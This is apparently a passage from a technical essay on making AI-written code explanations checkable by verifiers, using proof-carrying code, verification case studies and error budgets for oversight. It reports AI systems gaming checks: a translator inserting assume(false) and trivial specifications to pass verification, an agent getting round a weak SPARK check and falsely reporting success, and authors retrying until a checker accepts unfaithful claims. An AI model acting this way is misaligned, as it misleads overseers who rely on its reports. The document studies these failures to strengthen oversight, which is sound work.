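A verifier establishes only the first condition. The second is stricter than most readers need, because "Returns a position where the largest element is stored" would count as incomplete even for a reader who doesn't care which such position the program returns.

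Tests with wrong outputs can find gaps that experts have missed. In *VeriContest*, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) built a collection of 1,006 programming problems with specifications that people had reviewed for completeness. They then converted 85% of the postconditions into executable programs, which they ran on wrong outputs, and reviewed the other 15% by hand. This found 60 incomplete postconditions. One problem was to find the first and last positions of a number in a sorted array, with −1 for both if the number was absent. The postcondition did not forbid other negative positions, so it accepted [−9, −8].

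If each input has only one correct output, a checker can look for an omission by searching for a second output that satisfies the claims. *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026) makes this assumption and tests altered outputs. For `Max`, a solver could search all arrays at once by looking for an array and two different results that both satisfy the claims. If the explanation doesn't say that the result must be in the array, the solver might return [3, 7, 5] with the results 7 and 8. Adding that claim could let the solver prove that no array has two such results. If an explanation leaves a choice open on purpose, the checker can show both results to the supervisor, who can decide whether the difference matters.

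A test that changes only the returned value can't represent the mutant that sorts the array, because that mutant returns the correct number. To cover side effects, the recorded output also has to include the final contents of any data the method can change.

### Looking for a trivial program

An adversarial check looks for the simplest program that satisfies the claims. *AlphaVerus* (Aggarwal, Parno and Welleck, 2024) uses this check when translating Dafny programs into Verus. For each translated specification, a language model makes 32 attempts to write a simple program that satisfies it, often a trivial one, such as one that returns an empty array. If any attempt passes verification, the system discards the translation.

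Searching for a trivial program that satisfies the explanation would expose the missing claim that the result is in the array, for a Rust version of `Max` that uses 32-bit integers. A program could ignore the array and always return 2,147,483,647, the largest such integer. No constant works in Dafny, where integers have no upper limit, but `MaxPlusOne` still satisfies the incomplete explanation. Failing to find a trivial program is therefore weak evidence that an explanation is complete.

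Some correct programs are trivial, such as one that returns the first element of an array. When an explanation checker finds a program that fits the explanation, it should therefore report an omission only if that program behaves differently from the real one.

Aggarwal and colleagues removed this check and two other filters in a test on 100 programs. Their system learned from its own accepted translations, and it soon began adding `assume(false)`, a debugging command that makes Verus accept any program, to all of them. After the researchers blocked the command, the system found other shortcuts, including trivial specifications. Because they removed all three filters together, the experiment does not show how much the search for trivial programs contributed.

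### Verified programs with weak specifications

A program described as "verified" can still fall short of what someone wanted in several ways. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three "surfaces" on which verified code can fail.

| Surface | Question | What a pass can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier acceptance | Does the verifier accept the program? | The contract may have no postcondition |
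| Specification binding | Does a postcondition refer to the separate specification? | The specification may be too weak |
| Specification fidelity | Does the specification capture the requirement? | The tests may not cover the difference |

They reproduced another team's system, in which a language model writes Dafny code that a compiler turns into Python. They used Claude Opus 4.7 and HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, with ten attempts at each. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the samples. But only 1.9% of the accepted samples had a postcondition that referred to a definition in the separate specification, and 94.7% had no postcondition.

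Much of this gap comes from the prompt. Its example had no postcondition, only a list of expected test results, which Dafny assumes during verification and checks when the program runs. Dafny still proved other properties, such as termination, and 92.6% of the samples passed HumanEval's basic tests, but the proofs rarely established that the code did what the problem asked.

Vempaty and colleagues warn that a missing reference to the specification does not prove that a claim is vacuous. The contract for `Max` determines the result exactly, but it would fail their test because it contains its formulas directly instead of referring to a separate definition. A postcondition that refers to a definition such as "true for every number" would pass.

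The researchers also tested their own system, which requires such a reference in every verified component. On two sets of Rust problems, 11.48% and 14.82% of the fully verified programs still failed hidden tests. These failures may be due to weak specifications, faulty tests, or errors in the translation from Dafny to Rust.

Hidden tests can miss weak specifications too, because they run the code and not the contract. In the second set, 1,316 verified programs passed the hidden tests, but only 535 (40.7%) also passed checks on their preconditions and postconditions. The other 781 contracts could have misled a supervisor who relied on them as explanations, even though the code passed every test.

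Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, found similar flaws in a large collection of formal specifications in Dafny, Verus and Lean. Language models had to write a program and a proof for each specification. The researchers inspected five randomly chosen successes for each combination of language and problem source. About 9% of the specifications were too weak, and another 15% were poor translations. When a Dafny specification was weak, the models gave trivial but correct solutions.

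This sample was small and included only successes. Weak specifications are easier to satisfy, so they were probably more common in the sample than in the whole collection.

### Side effects and frame conditions

An explanation can't list everything a program leaves unchanged, so a *frame condition* lists what the program may change and requires everything else to stay the same. For `Max`, the frame condition is that no existing data changes. This rules out the mutant that sorts the array, as well as methods that change a second array or a shared counter, even if nobody anticipated them.

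In Dafny, the `modifies` line, or its absence, sets the frame condition. Contracts for C need an explicit list of what a function may write to. According to *AutoFraming* (2026), contracts from two earlier AI tools often had missing, incomplete or imprecise lists. The paper's tool first works out which memory a function writes to, and a language model then writes the rest of the contract.

A frame condition limits where changes can occur but doesn't describe them. A method with `modifies a` may sort the array or fill it with zeros. Amster and colleagues dropped four altered contracts from their test set because only frame conditions remained, which left nothing to compare with the English requirement. An explanation such as "Sorts the array" needs both a frame condition and claims that the new contents are in order and are the same elements as before.

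A complete claim about the result and a frame condition can together rule out some deliberately hidden behaviour. Suppose someone changes `Max` to add 1 to the result whenever the first element is 7,319. Ordinary tests would probably miss this, but the membership claim must hold for every array, so the verifier could not prove it for the altered code. An explanation without the membership claim would still be true of the altered method.

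A frame condition covers only what the formal semantics includes. If someone adds `print a[..];` to `Max`, Dafny still proves all four claims, because printing changes no variable or array. Similarly, a program could send the array to another computer and still satisfy a contract that covers only the program's memory and result. To rule out such actions, the semantics would have to record them, for example in a log, and the frame condition would have to require that the log stay the same.

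### Concerns the reader must list in advance

Other omissions, such as how long `Max` takes, matter only to some readers, so the supervisor should give the AI system a fixed list of questions before it writes its explanation. Otherwise the system could leave out unfavourable facts, much as some AI-written descriptions of code changes understate the scope of those changes.

A checked explanation of `Max` might then include this table:

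| Question | Answer | Label |
|---|---|---|
| What does it return? | The largest element | Proved |
| What existing data can it change? | None | Proved |
| Does it always finish? | Yes | Proved |
| Does it send or print any data? | No | Not checked |
| How long can it take? | No answer | Not stated |

The label "not stated" shows the supervisor that the explanation never mentions running time, which they might not notice in ordinary prose.

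An explanation can have something under each general heading and still omit an important detail. *BeSpec* (2026) divides specifications into seven types of clause, including conditions, processes and outputs. One example is a game in which a player may erase the element at position i if it is not divisible by i + 1. The initial clauses covered the input, the condition for erasing, the action and the goal, but none specified whether the remaining elements move to new positions after each deletion. That detail determines which elements the player can erase next.

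Each concern may also need its own question. In *When Talk Isn't Code* (2026), AI agents wrote network software from specifications, and the researchers tested it against known attacks. Adding one missing requirement cut the success rate of the corresponding attack from 100% to 34% but did not affect the other checks. The experiment concerned instructions for writing code, so it is only indirect evidence about explanations, but it suggests that asking an AI system about one security risk will not reliably lead it to address the others.

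A fixed list also can't include concerns that nobody has thought of. Mutants and searches for a second output can suggest some of these by showing two behaviours that both fit the explanation. If the supervisor cares about the difference, they can add a question about it to the list for later programs.

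## Attaching proofs to explanations, after proof-carrying code

An AI system that writes a program and an explanation could also supply the proofs. The supervisor would then need only a proof checker, and would not have to trust the source of the proofs. Operating-system researchers developed this approach in the 1990s for code from untrusted senders.

### Proof-carrying code

A *packet filter* is a small program that an application supplies to select the network messages it wants. The filter runs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, where one bad memory access can crash the machine. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula and Lee (1996) showed how a kernel could safely accept filters from untrusted sources. They called the method *proof-carrying code*.

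1. The kernel's developers publish a *safety policy*. A packet filter may read the packet, may read and write a small scratch area, and may only jump forwards, so it always finishes.
2. The producer applies published rules to the filter's machine code. The result is a formula whose truth guarantees that the code obeys the policy.
3. The producer proves the formula and puts the proof in the same file as the code. For code with loops, the file also contains the loop invariants.
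4. The kernel derives the formula again from the code it received, and checks that the attached proof proves that formula.
5. If it does, the kernel runs the code at full speed, without testing each memory access.

Suppose the policy guarantees that every packet has at least 64 bytes. An instruction that reads the byte at position 12 then produces the formula 12 < 64, which is easy to prove. If the filter calculates the position from the packet's contents, it must first compare the position with the packet's length, and the proof uses the result of that comparison.

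Because of step 4, the kernel never relies on the producer's version of the formula. If someone alters the code in transit, the kernel derives a formula for the altered code, and the old proof usually won't prove that formula. If it does, the altered code also obeys the policy.

Necula and Lee tested four filters of 8 to 47 instructions. Each file, including the proof, was roughly 400 to 1,000 bytes, and checking it took 1 to 3 milliseconds. Even the longest filter had less than 200 bytes of instructions, so most of each file was proof and supporting data. The kernel checks the proof only once, when it loads the filter. The filters then ran faster than those that used alternatives such as interpreting the code or adding a test before each memory access. *Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) applied the method to assembly code that extends programs written in the language ML.

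These proofs do not show that a filter selects the right packets. The kernel doesn't require this, because a wrong selection harms only the application that asked for it. But a supervisor reading an explanation usually needs to know what the program is meant to do and whether it does it.

### A certificate for an explanation

The kernel's developers write one policy for all packet filters. In an explanation, the AI system chooses what to assert, so each sentence needs its own formal claim. The supervisor can regain some control by asking a fixed list of questions, but the answers still need new formulas for each program.

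A certificate for an explanation could have five parts: the sentence, the formal claim for each piece of it, the proof or the data needed to rebuild one, a *hash* of the code, and a list of assumptions. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file, and in practice any change to the file changes it. The certificate for `Max` might look like this:

```
program      SHA-256 hash of Max.dfy
explanation  SHA-256 hash of the text that the supervisor reads

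sentence     "Given a non-empty array, returns its largest element
              and does not change the array."

"Given a non-empty array"      requires a.Length > 0
"largest"                      ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < a.Length ==> a[k] <= m
"element"                      ensures exists k :: 0 <= k < a.Length && a[k] == m
"does not change the array"    ensures a[..] == old(a[..])

proof data   invariant 1 <= i <= a.Length
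             invariant forall k :: 0 <= k < i ==> a[k] <= m
             invariant exists k :: 0 <= k < i && a[k] == m
             decreases a.Length - i

assumptions  The caller passes a non-empty array.
             No other thread writes to the array during the call.
             Dafny, Boogie, Z3 and the compiler work correctly.
             Each formula means the same as the words beside it.
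```

The checker first computes both hashes and rejects the certificate if either differs. It then combines the code with the claims and invariants and generates the verification conditions itself, as the kernel does in step 4. If the conditions hold, it looks for assumptions that the certificate does not list, such as an `assume` statement or an unproved contract for a library function. Finally, it labels each sentence and prints the relevant assumptions next to it.

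The proved claims do not need the hash of the program, because the checker generates their conditions from the current code. The hash matters for sentences labelled "not checked", such as a statement of purpose, which somebody may have written about an older version. It identifies only the source file, so whether the explanation holds for the compiled program that people run still depends on the compiler.

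Most of the proof data consists of loop invariants. To remove Z3 from the list of assumptions, the AI system would also have to supply the steps that Z3 fills in. This Lean proof covers one of them, the upper bound when the loop finds a larger element:

```lean
theorem upper_bound_step (a : Nat → Int) (m : Int) (i : Nat)
    (inv : ∀ k, k < i → a k ≤ m) (h : m < a i) :
    ∀ k, k < i + 1 → a k ≤ a i := by
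  intro k hk
  by_cases hki : k = i
  · subst hki
    exact Int.le_refl _
  · have hlt : k < i := by omega
    exact Int.le_trans (inv k hlt) (Int.le_of_lt h)
```

The lines before `:= by` state the theorem that if no element before position i exceeds m, and the element at i is greater than m, then no element up to and including i exceeds the element at i. The proof covers the cases k = i and k < i, as in the earlier argument about this formula. A complete certificate would need a proof like this for every verification condition, and the checker would have to generate the theorem statements itself.

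A certificate that a sentence is false can be much shorter, because a counterexample input is enough. For the faulty `Max` that starts with m = 0, the certificate could be the array [−4, −2], since the checker can run the method on it.

### The assumption that no proof covers

The certificate for `Max` would also pass if the explanation called the result the "smallest" element. The AI system would only have to change the quoted words to match, leave the formulas unchanged and recalculate the hash of the explanation. The supervisor would then read "returns its smallest element" with the label "proved".

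The last assumption on the list is false in this case, and the proof does not depend on it. The certificate can include evidence for that assumption, such as the result of a blind back-translation and whether the translator had seen the code. A reviewer can also sign it, but a signature shows only who accepted the translation.

*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) addresses the same gap in systems that use language models to search documents, answer questions or take actions. A certificate is valid if Lean's kernel accepts it and its proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms and any further assumptions it declares. The second condition is necessary because Lean's placeholder `sorry` can stand in for any missing proof. Koomullil sorts the further assumptions into unproved mathematics, cryptographic assumptions, and judgements by people or machine-learning systems.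 Five assumptions of the last kind are permanent. One of them concerns how a model splits an answer into separate claims, which is also the first step in translating an explanation.

When only part of an answer can be certified, Koomullil's design keeps the most valuable certifiable part and records what it dropped. An explanation of code should not drop refuted sentences in this way, because they may point to a bug.

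One of Koomullil's experiments shows that a system can fail even when its proofs are checked. A Lean-checked system had to stop an AI agent from taking unsafe actions in a file system. It blocked 67% of the unsafe actions that Koomullil had planted, short of the 95% goal, and blocked no legitimate ones. A list of forbidden patterns blocked 28% of the unsafe actions. The proofs needed no axioms, but the rules they enforced did not cover all the unsafe actions.

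### When the code changes

Programmers change code constantly, and a certificate covers only one version. How much of it survives depends on the change.

| Change to `Max` | Loop invariants | Lean proof above | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| `a[i] > m` becomes `a[i] >= m` | Still work | Needs a small repair | Still true |
| The loop scans from right to left | Need rewriting | Needs rewriting | Still true |
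| The method starts with m = 0 and scans from position 0 | The membership invariant fails | Still works | False for arrays with only negative numbers |

The change in the first row does not affect the result, but it breaks the Lean proof because the proof assumes m < a[i] and the new code guarantees only m ≤ a[i]. Z3 can still verify the invariants because it searches for the proof steps again. Attaching a complete proof therefore requires less trust in the solver but more upkeep than attaching only the invariants.

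In the third row, the Lean proof still checks even though the explanation is now false, because the proof concerns only the upper bound. After any change, the checker has to test every claim again. If an old proof no longer works, the sentence should go back to "not decided" until someone finds a new proof or a counterexample.

AI systems can do much of the repair. According to slides from Lean (2026), Ilya Sergey used Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 to verify part of the compiler for Move, a language for programs that run on blockchains. Claude repaired broken proofs, carried changes over to similar ones and handled routine cases. The 39,000 lines took 27 working days instead of an estimated five to six months. New proof strategies still needed a person, and reasoning about calls between functions took two days.

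An agent that repairs a proof might also weaken the claim. In *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST*, Shlyakhtun, Gryzlov and colleagues (2026) verified parts of a decompression library. Over 1,595 sessions on one function, agents wrote proofs and made revisions that people had approved, but only people could decide on the specifications and the models behind them. Similarly, any change to a sentence in an explanation, or to its formula, would need a new check of their meaning.

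### What proofs cost now

For most of the history of verification, proofs took too much work to be practical for ordinary programs. For example, seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 8,700 lines of C, took experts years to verify (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026, *The proof is in the spec*). Three projects from 2026 show how much less work proofs can now take, and how narrow the proved claims can still be.

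**Open-source libraries.** Working with the company Theorem, Anthropic had Claude prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) also reports that Claude found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The project started from existing *fuzz tests*, small programs that feed a library many automatically generated inputs to see whether it crashes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports proofs that 239 such programs exit normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion, on every input under 64 megabytes.

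The proofs assume a mathematical model of Linux and a RISC-V processor, and cover only single-threaded programs. "This library cannot crash" would therefore be an unfaithful summary of such a proof, because people may call functions that the test never calls, or run the library on a different processor.

The proofs are far longer than the programs. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports about 600,000 lines of proof for a program of 18,000 instructions, or roughly 33 lines per instruction. It also describes one bug that Claude found, a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files.

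**Signal.** Google DeepMind used the AlphaProof Code system to verify code from the messaging app Signal. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) reports that the system's agents wrote over three million lines of Lean to verify Signal's core cryptographic protections down to machine instructions. According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026), the proofs concern selected guarantees in a small test program for one-to-one sessions and messages. They do not cover the whole app or its whole protocol library.

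Human experts decided what the agents should prove. Schock (2026) writes in *AlphaProof Code* that the work took four weeks and that people had to review only about 1% of the code base. If that means 1% of the Lean code, they still had more than 30,000 lines to read. DeepMind also put two previously fixed bugs back into a separate copy of the code. In both cases the system proved that the copy was insecure, so an AI system can supply a certificate for a refutation even when the claim is much more complicated than the one about `Max`.

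*Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (Paraskevopoulou, 2026) describes using Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 to verify one stage of CertiCoq, a compiler for the language of the proof assistant Rocq. This stage names every intermediate result, so f(g(x)) becomes "let y be g(x), then call f(y)". The proof shows that the stage preserves the meaning of every program it covers, whereas translation validation would check one program at a time.

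The work took about 96 hours and produced roughly 7,800 lines. Experts had spent several months on a similar proof for a related compiler stage, and one of them had tried to write this proof by hand but set it aside as too complex. Claude had the earlier proof as a template, and people guided it and reviewed the results, but nobody wrote any of the proof by hand.

The main theorem covers only source programs that terminate. The method that the earlier proof used for programs that run forever does not work for this stage, as Claude showed by proving a counterexample. The sentence "This stage does not change what a program does" would therefore need the condition "if the program terminates". The paper's statement about whole programs is also limited, because it compares data structures piece by piece but counts any two functions as matching. If a program returns a function, that statement alone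 does not show that the compiled function behaves like the original. The more general theorem from which the statement follows does compare functions.

*Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) estimates that verification costs a few dollars per line of Rust, though the cost varied greatly between algorithms and models. The agents it describes proved about 5,100 theorems in 125,000 lines. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) describes a system that verified curve25519-dalek, a library that Signal uses, in 11.4 hours for $466.99. That price excludes the contracts for the library's public functions and a collection of trusted mathematical facts, which the system received as input. The proof does not cover the faster versions of the code that use special processor instructions.

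At a few dollars per line, certifying a 1,000-line program would cost several thousand dollars. This may be reasonable for cryptography, but few supervisors would pay it for every change that an AI agent makes in a day. Cryptographic code also has unusually precise specifications, whereas for an explanation somebody would first have to write and check the formal claims.

Checking a large proof can also take a lot of time and memory. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard describes trying to check Anthropic's 13 million lines of Lean for Fermat's Last Theorem. His own machine ran out of memory, and he needed one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Necula and Lee's kernel could check a proof in milliseconds because the filters were tiny and the policy was simple. Certificates for explanations of large programs would have to be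 split up so that a supervisor could check one function without rebuilding everything.

### The dispute over definitions and models

In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) argues that writing proofs is an ideal job for language models. If a model writes nonsense, a small checker rejects it and the model tries again, so a supervisor could rely on AI-written code without reviewing it by hand. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for the company Runtime Verification, reply that the difficulty has moved elsewhere now that proofs are easier to produce. A checker can confirm that a theorem follows from its definitions, but not that the formal model matches the program or that the specification captures what people want.

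Researchers asked Claude for a formal model of the code that Etcd, a distributed database, uses to keep its copies consistent. Claude produced something close to the textbook description of the algorithm, which passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. In a model of another system, ZooKeeper, old votes stayed in a set, whereas the real code overwrites them. Formal models written by leading AI systems scored nearly 100% for syntax but only about 46% for agreement with the code.

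A wrong definition can also make a false statement provable. Another of their examples is the deliberately wrong step "3ˣ = 5, so 3ˣ⁺² = 51", where the correct value is 9 × 5 = 45. An AI translator declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the claim became vacuously true and therefore provable.

A mistake in formalizing a claim is easier to catch if it makes the claim false, because the proof then fails. For example, Buzzard shows a Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that doesn't exclude zero. Nobody can prove it, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³ is a counterexample. A mistake that weakens the claim, however, only makes it easier to prove.

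Buzzard also gives an example of how much a reader may have to check. Axiom, an AI company, proved a famous classification theorem in Lean. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones. He considers the proof's existence the strongest evidence that the statement is right. That reasoning works for a hard theorem that a random error would probably make false. It gives much less support to a claim about a program, because an AI system can weaken the claim until it is easy to prove.

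Such errors have reached finished software. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) reports on security software that AI agents wrote and verified in SPARK, a language with its own prover. An encoder that was correct for only one set of parameters passed verification, as did a transposed step in deriving cryptographic keys. In another case, an agent got around a weak check and reported success.

To reduce the risk from models, Tolmach and Klaus recommend replacing the AI translator in that step with one that follows fixed rules based on the language's formal semantics. A mistake in a rule then affects every program in the same way, and one correction fixes them all. They also suggest differential fuzzing of the model against the real program, which takes less effort than a proof but can miss differences.

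Proofs about compiled programs require neither translating the source code nor trusting the compiler. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, describes a Lean proof that covers a Linux program's run on an x86 processor, from the moment the system starts it until it exits. x86 processors and the glibc library are much more common than the RISC-V processors and simpler library in Anthropic's project, but they are harder to model. One text-comparison function has 316 instructions in the x86 version and 14 in the RISC-V one.

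Leip's theorem still assumes a specific processor, no outside interference, and an operating system that grants certain requests for memory. It also allows the program to crash during startup. A proof about machine instructions can also be harder to connect to an explanation. The explanation "returns its largest element" is easy to compare with a Dafny contract, but in machine code the array is a range of memory addresses and the result is a value in a register.

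Leip points out that the work on the processor model and the checker is done only once, because many proofs can use them. One definition of "the program does not crash" can also be used for thousands of programs, much as one safety policy covered all packet filters, so it is worth reviewing carefully. Most sentences in an explanation need formulas that can't be reused as widely. For example, the formula for "returns its largest element" may be useful for only one method.

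A second checker written by different people could catch a bug in a proof assistant's kernel, but it would still accept a proof of a misstated claim. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that members of the Lean community checked the 17 million lines of that proof the day after its release. They confirmed that the formal statement was the right one, that the code compiled and proved it, and that the proof did not exploit a bug in Lean's kernel.

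A correct proof may not cover all the software that a program needs. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, kirancodes tested a verified version of the compression library zlib with generated inputs and found a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that runs compiled Lean programs. A certificate should therefore list the runtime among its assumptions.

The text that people must review can be much shorter than the proof. In *Formal Verification of an Out-of-Order Multiprocessor against an In-Order Weak-Memory ISA* (2026), AI agents wrote most of the proof that a complex processor design obeys a simpler description, and the researchers reviewed roughly 500 lines of definitions. The agents also found an error in the specification and proposed the correction. How the material is presented to reviewers also matters. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal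 Verification with Claude* reports that the company found most of the problems in its project only after building a tool to help people review it.

DeMillo and Lipton (2026) raise a more fundamental objection in *The Industrialization of Noise*. In 1979, with Alan Perlis, they argued that people come to believe a theorem by reading, criticizing and reusing its proof. They now call a large release of AI-written mathematics a "sterile repository of dead logical artifacts" because it separates solving problems from understanding them.

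A supervisor can rely on the proof about `Max` without reading it, provided that the checker works and the claims are right. But someone who reads a proof may notice that it never uses an important condition, or that it proves less than its title suggests. Nobody will find such problems by reading 600,000 lines of proof for one program, so the sentences and formulas in the certificate need closer review than they would if people still read the proofs.

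## What scalable oversight would gain

Few supervisors will ever read a 600,000-line proof. The reason to produce one is that it could make a much shorter text trustworthy. The case for checked explanations as a method of scalable oversight depends on three premises:

- AI systems write more code than people can read.
- People can read and understand an explanation of that code.
- A checked explanation lets the supervisor trust a checker instead of the AI system that wrote the explanation.

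If all three are true, a supervisor can decide whether to approve a program without reading it.

### How much code people still read

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. The companies' review records are private, so the researchers studied public projects from 224 organizations that work on AI. Between early 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, the median regular contributor's code output rose 183%. Over the same period, human comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of their earlier rate on pull requests with detectable AI use, and to 46% on the others.

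People still formally reviewed about 80% of pull requests without detectable AI use, the same share as before. They seem to open most changes but comment less on each line, perhaps because they pay less attention or because the code is more routine. Review was much rarer for accounts that merged at least 300 pull requests in a quarter, many of them probably automated. By the end of the study, people had reviewed fewer than 30% of those accounts' changes.

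These figures are about the amount of code, not its difficulty. Bodkin and colleagues expect volume to overwhelm reviewers long before AI systems write code that experts can't understand. A checked explanation would help with volume because it is shorter than the code, but it would help less with code that is too difficult to explain briefly.

### Whether people understand specifications and summaries

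People are bad at judging formal specifications. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, asked 62 people whether sets of temporal-logic formulas would keep a simulated capture-the-flag player safe and let it complete its task. On average, they were right 45% of the time. They tended to approve the specifications, so they did better on valid ones than on invalid ones.

*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali et al., 2026) found the same tendency among 86 Python programmers. The participants saw a correct function and judged whether a postcondition written by a language model described it. They recognized 74% of the correct postconditions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases. Programming experience made no detectable difference.

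One function returned the unique elements that two lists share. A faulty postcondition kept duplicates from the first list, so for [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4] it required [1, 1] instead of [1]. Only 10% of the participants who saw this postcondition noticed the error.

Adding an English comment that described the postcondition did not improve participants' accuracy, even when the comment was exact. Participants who saw a comment that left out part of the postcondition were right 54% of the time, compared with 63% for those who saw no comment, although this difference may be due to chance. They were also more confident than those who saw no comment. An incomplete explanation may therefore be worse than none, which is a reason to check for omissions as well as errors.

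Readers' ratings of a specification's understandability are weak evidence that they understand it, since confidence did not track accuracy. In *SpecSyn* (2026), 17 students trained in formal specifications rated machine-written specifications about as highly as the reference versions, but nobody tested what the students had understood.

A supervisor with a checked explanation has an easier task than the participants in these studies. The verifier compares the formula with the code, and another tool compares the formula with the sentence. The supervisor only has to compare English sentences with what they wanted. *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming* gives some evidence about that task. Two programmers examined about 200 bugs from each of two models, alongside documentation a tool had derived from the faulty code. They judged 82% of DeepSeek V4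 Flash's bugs and 83% of Claude Opus 4.7's to be recognizable from the documentation alone.

However, the two programmers already knew which tests had failed. Their result shows that the documentation usually contained the necessary information, but a user might still miss it. In the main experiment, feedback on the documentation raised the share of correct programs from 29–73% to 65–94%, but the "users" were language models that could see a correct program. In the trial with real people, the eight participants also produced more correct code with this system than with three alternatives.

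It is plausible that people can understand explanations, but this has been poorly tested. There is stronger evidence that people should not be the ones who check formulas.

### An error budget

The third premise depends on how often the checker accepts a wrong translation. Suppose an explanation has ten sentences, and the translator has an independent 10% chance of getting each one wrong. Suppose also that claimcheck, the tool that compares a sentence with a blind back-translation of its formula, performs as well as it did on Dafny contracts. Amster and colleagues found that it caught 94.5% of the mismatches there and accepted 91.7% of the faithful claims.

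```
Undetected mismatch in one sentence:       0.10 × (1 − 0.945)      = 0.0055
At least one in ten sentences:             1 − (1 − 0.0055)^10     ≈ 0.054
Faithful sentences flagged, on average:    10 × 0.90 × (1 − 0.917) ≈ 0.75
Unfaithful sentences flagged, on average:  10 × 0.10 × 0.945       ≈ 0.95
```

The check would reduce the share of explanations with at least one undetected mismatch from 65% to about 5%. But the supervisor would have to deal with about 1.7 flags per explanation, nearly half of them false alarms. About 84% of explanations would have at least one flag, so a supervisor who went back to the code for every flag would still read part of most programs.

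Longer explanations do worse. With 100 sentences, the chance of at least one undetected mismatch is 42%.

A mismatch misleads the supervisor only if the sentence is false and the verifier proves the wrong formula, so the 5% figure may overstate the danger. But translators make more mistakes on false sentences. When Liu and colleagues tested gpt-oss-120b on deliberately wrong or misleading assertions, its first translation was wrong 45.5% of the time. At that rate, claimcheck would miss a wrong formula for about 2.5% of false sentences, instead of 0.55%.

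### When the translator and the checker share errors

The budget assumes that claimcheck catches a translator's real mistakes as well as it caught planted ones. This assumption would be wrong if the models misread some words, such as "top", in the same way, because the back-translation would then look correct.

Suppose the checker never catches a misreading that it shares with the translator, and catches 94.5% of the rest:

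| Share of translation errors that the checker shares | Explanations with an undetected mismatch |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| One in ten | 14% |
| Half | 42% |
| All | 65% |

When errors cluster within an explanation, for example because one misunderstood word makes five sentences wrong, fewer explanations contain a mismatch, but those explanations contain several. The average number of undetected mismatches stays the same.

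Models share errors when they grade answers, although the studies of this did not involve formal translations. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten model judges, which together provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. The standard formula for correlated measurements gives the same figure, 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5. It also implies that any number of such judges would provide less information than five independent ones, because the limit is 1 / 0.21, or about 4.8.

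Using a judge from a different company may not help much. Hossain and colleagues found even stronger dependence among the most accurate judges, including those from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that as models become more capable, their errors become more similar, and *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between two different kinds of judge. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), a judge tends to mark a wrong answer as right if it would have given that answer itself.

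Comparing more translations does not solve this problem because, as *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out, a consistent shared error leaves no contradiction to detect. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to measure which mistakes the judges share. For explanations, people could write correct formulas for a few hundred sentences, run the translator on the same sentences, and measure the share of its real mistakes that the checker catches. That share should replace the 94.5% in the budget.

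### When the author optimizes against the checker

The budget also assumes that the AI system submits each explanation only once. Suppose it can reword an unfaithful claim and try again whenever the checker rejects it. If each attempt has an independent 5.5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 43% after ten attempts and 94% after fifty. Repeated attempts can get an unfaithful claim accepted even if the system has no intention to deceive.

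Limiting the number of attempts and recording every rejected version for the supervisor would reduce this problem. Having a separate system write the formulas and hiding the judge's verdict from the author would also help. Similar precautions apply to tests. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) argues that when the same AI system writes the code and its tests, the tests no longer count as independent evidence, and users have to check them too.

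The supervisor can rely on the checker, rather than the author, to establish whether a formula is true of the program. But they still depend on the translator and the judge, which may share the author's habits, and on whoever chose which facts to mention.

### Verified explanations as a training signal

A checker could also help train the models that write explanations. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to produce outputs that earn a reward. For explanations, a person or another model usually judges the text to set the reward. If the reward instead depended on how many claims a verifier proved, nobody would have to label examples, and false claims would earn no reward even if they sounded confident.

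The difficulty is that explanations other than the intended ones could also earn the reward. Suppose a model has to explain the faulty version of `Max`, which starts with m = 0 and returns 0 for an array of negative numbers.

| Explanation | Claims proved | What the supervisor learns |
|---|---|---|
| "Returns the largest element and does not change the array" | Two of three | The refuted claim exposes the bug |
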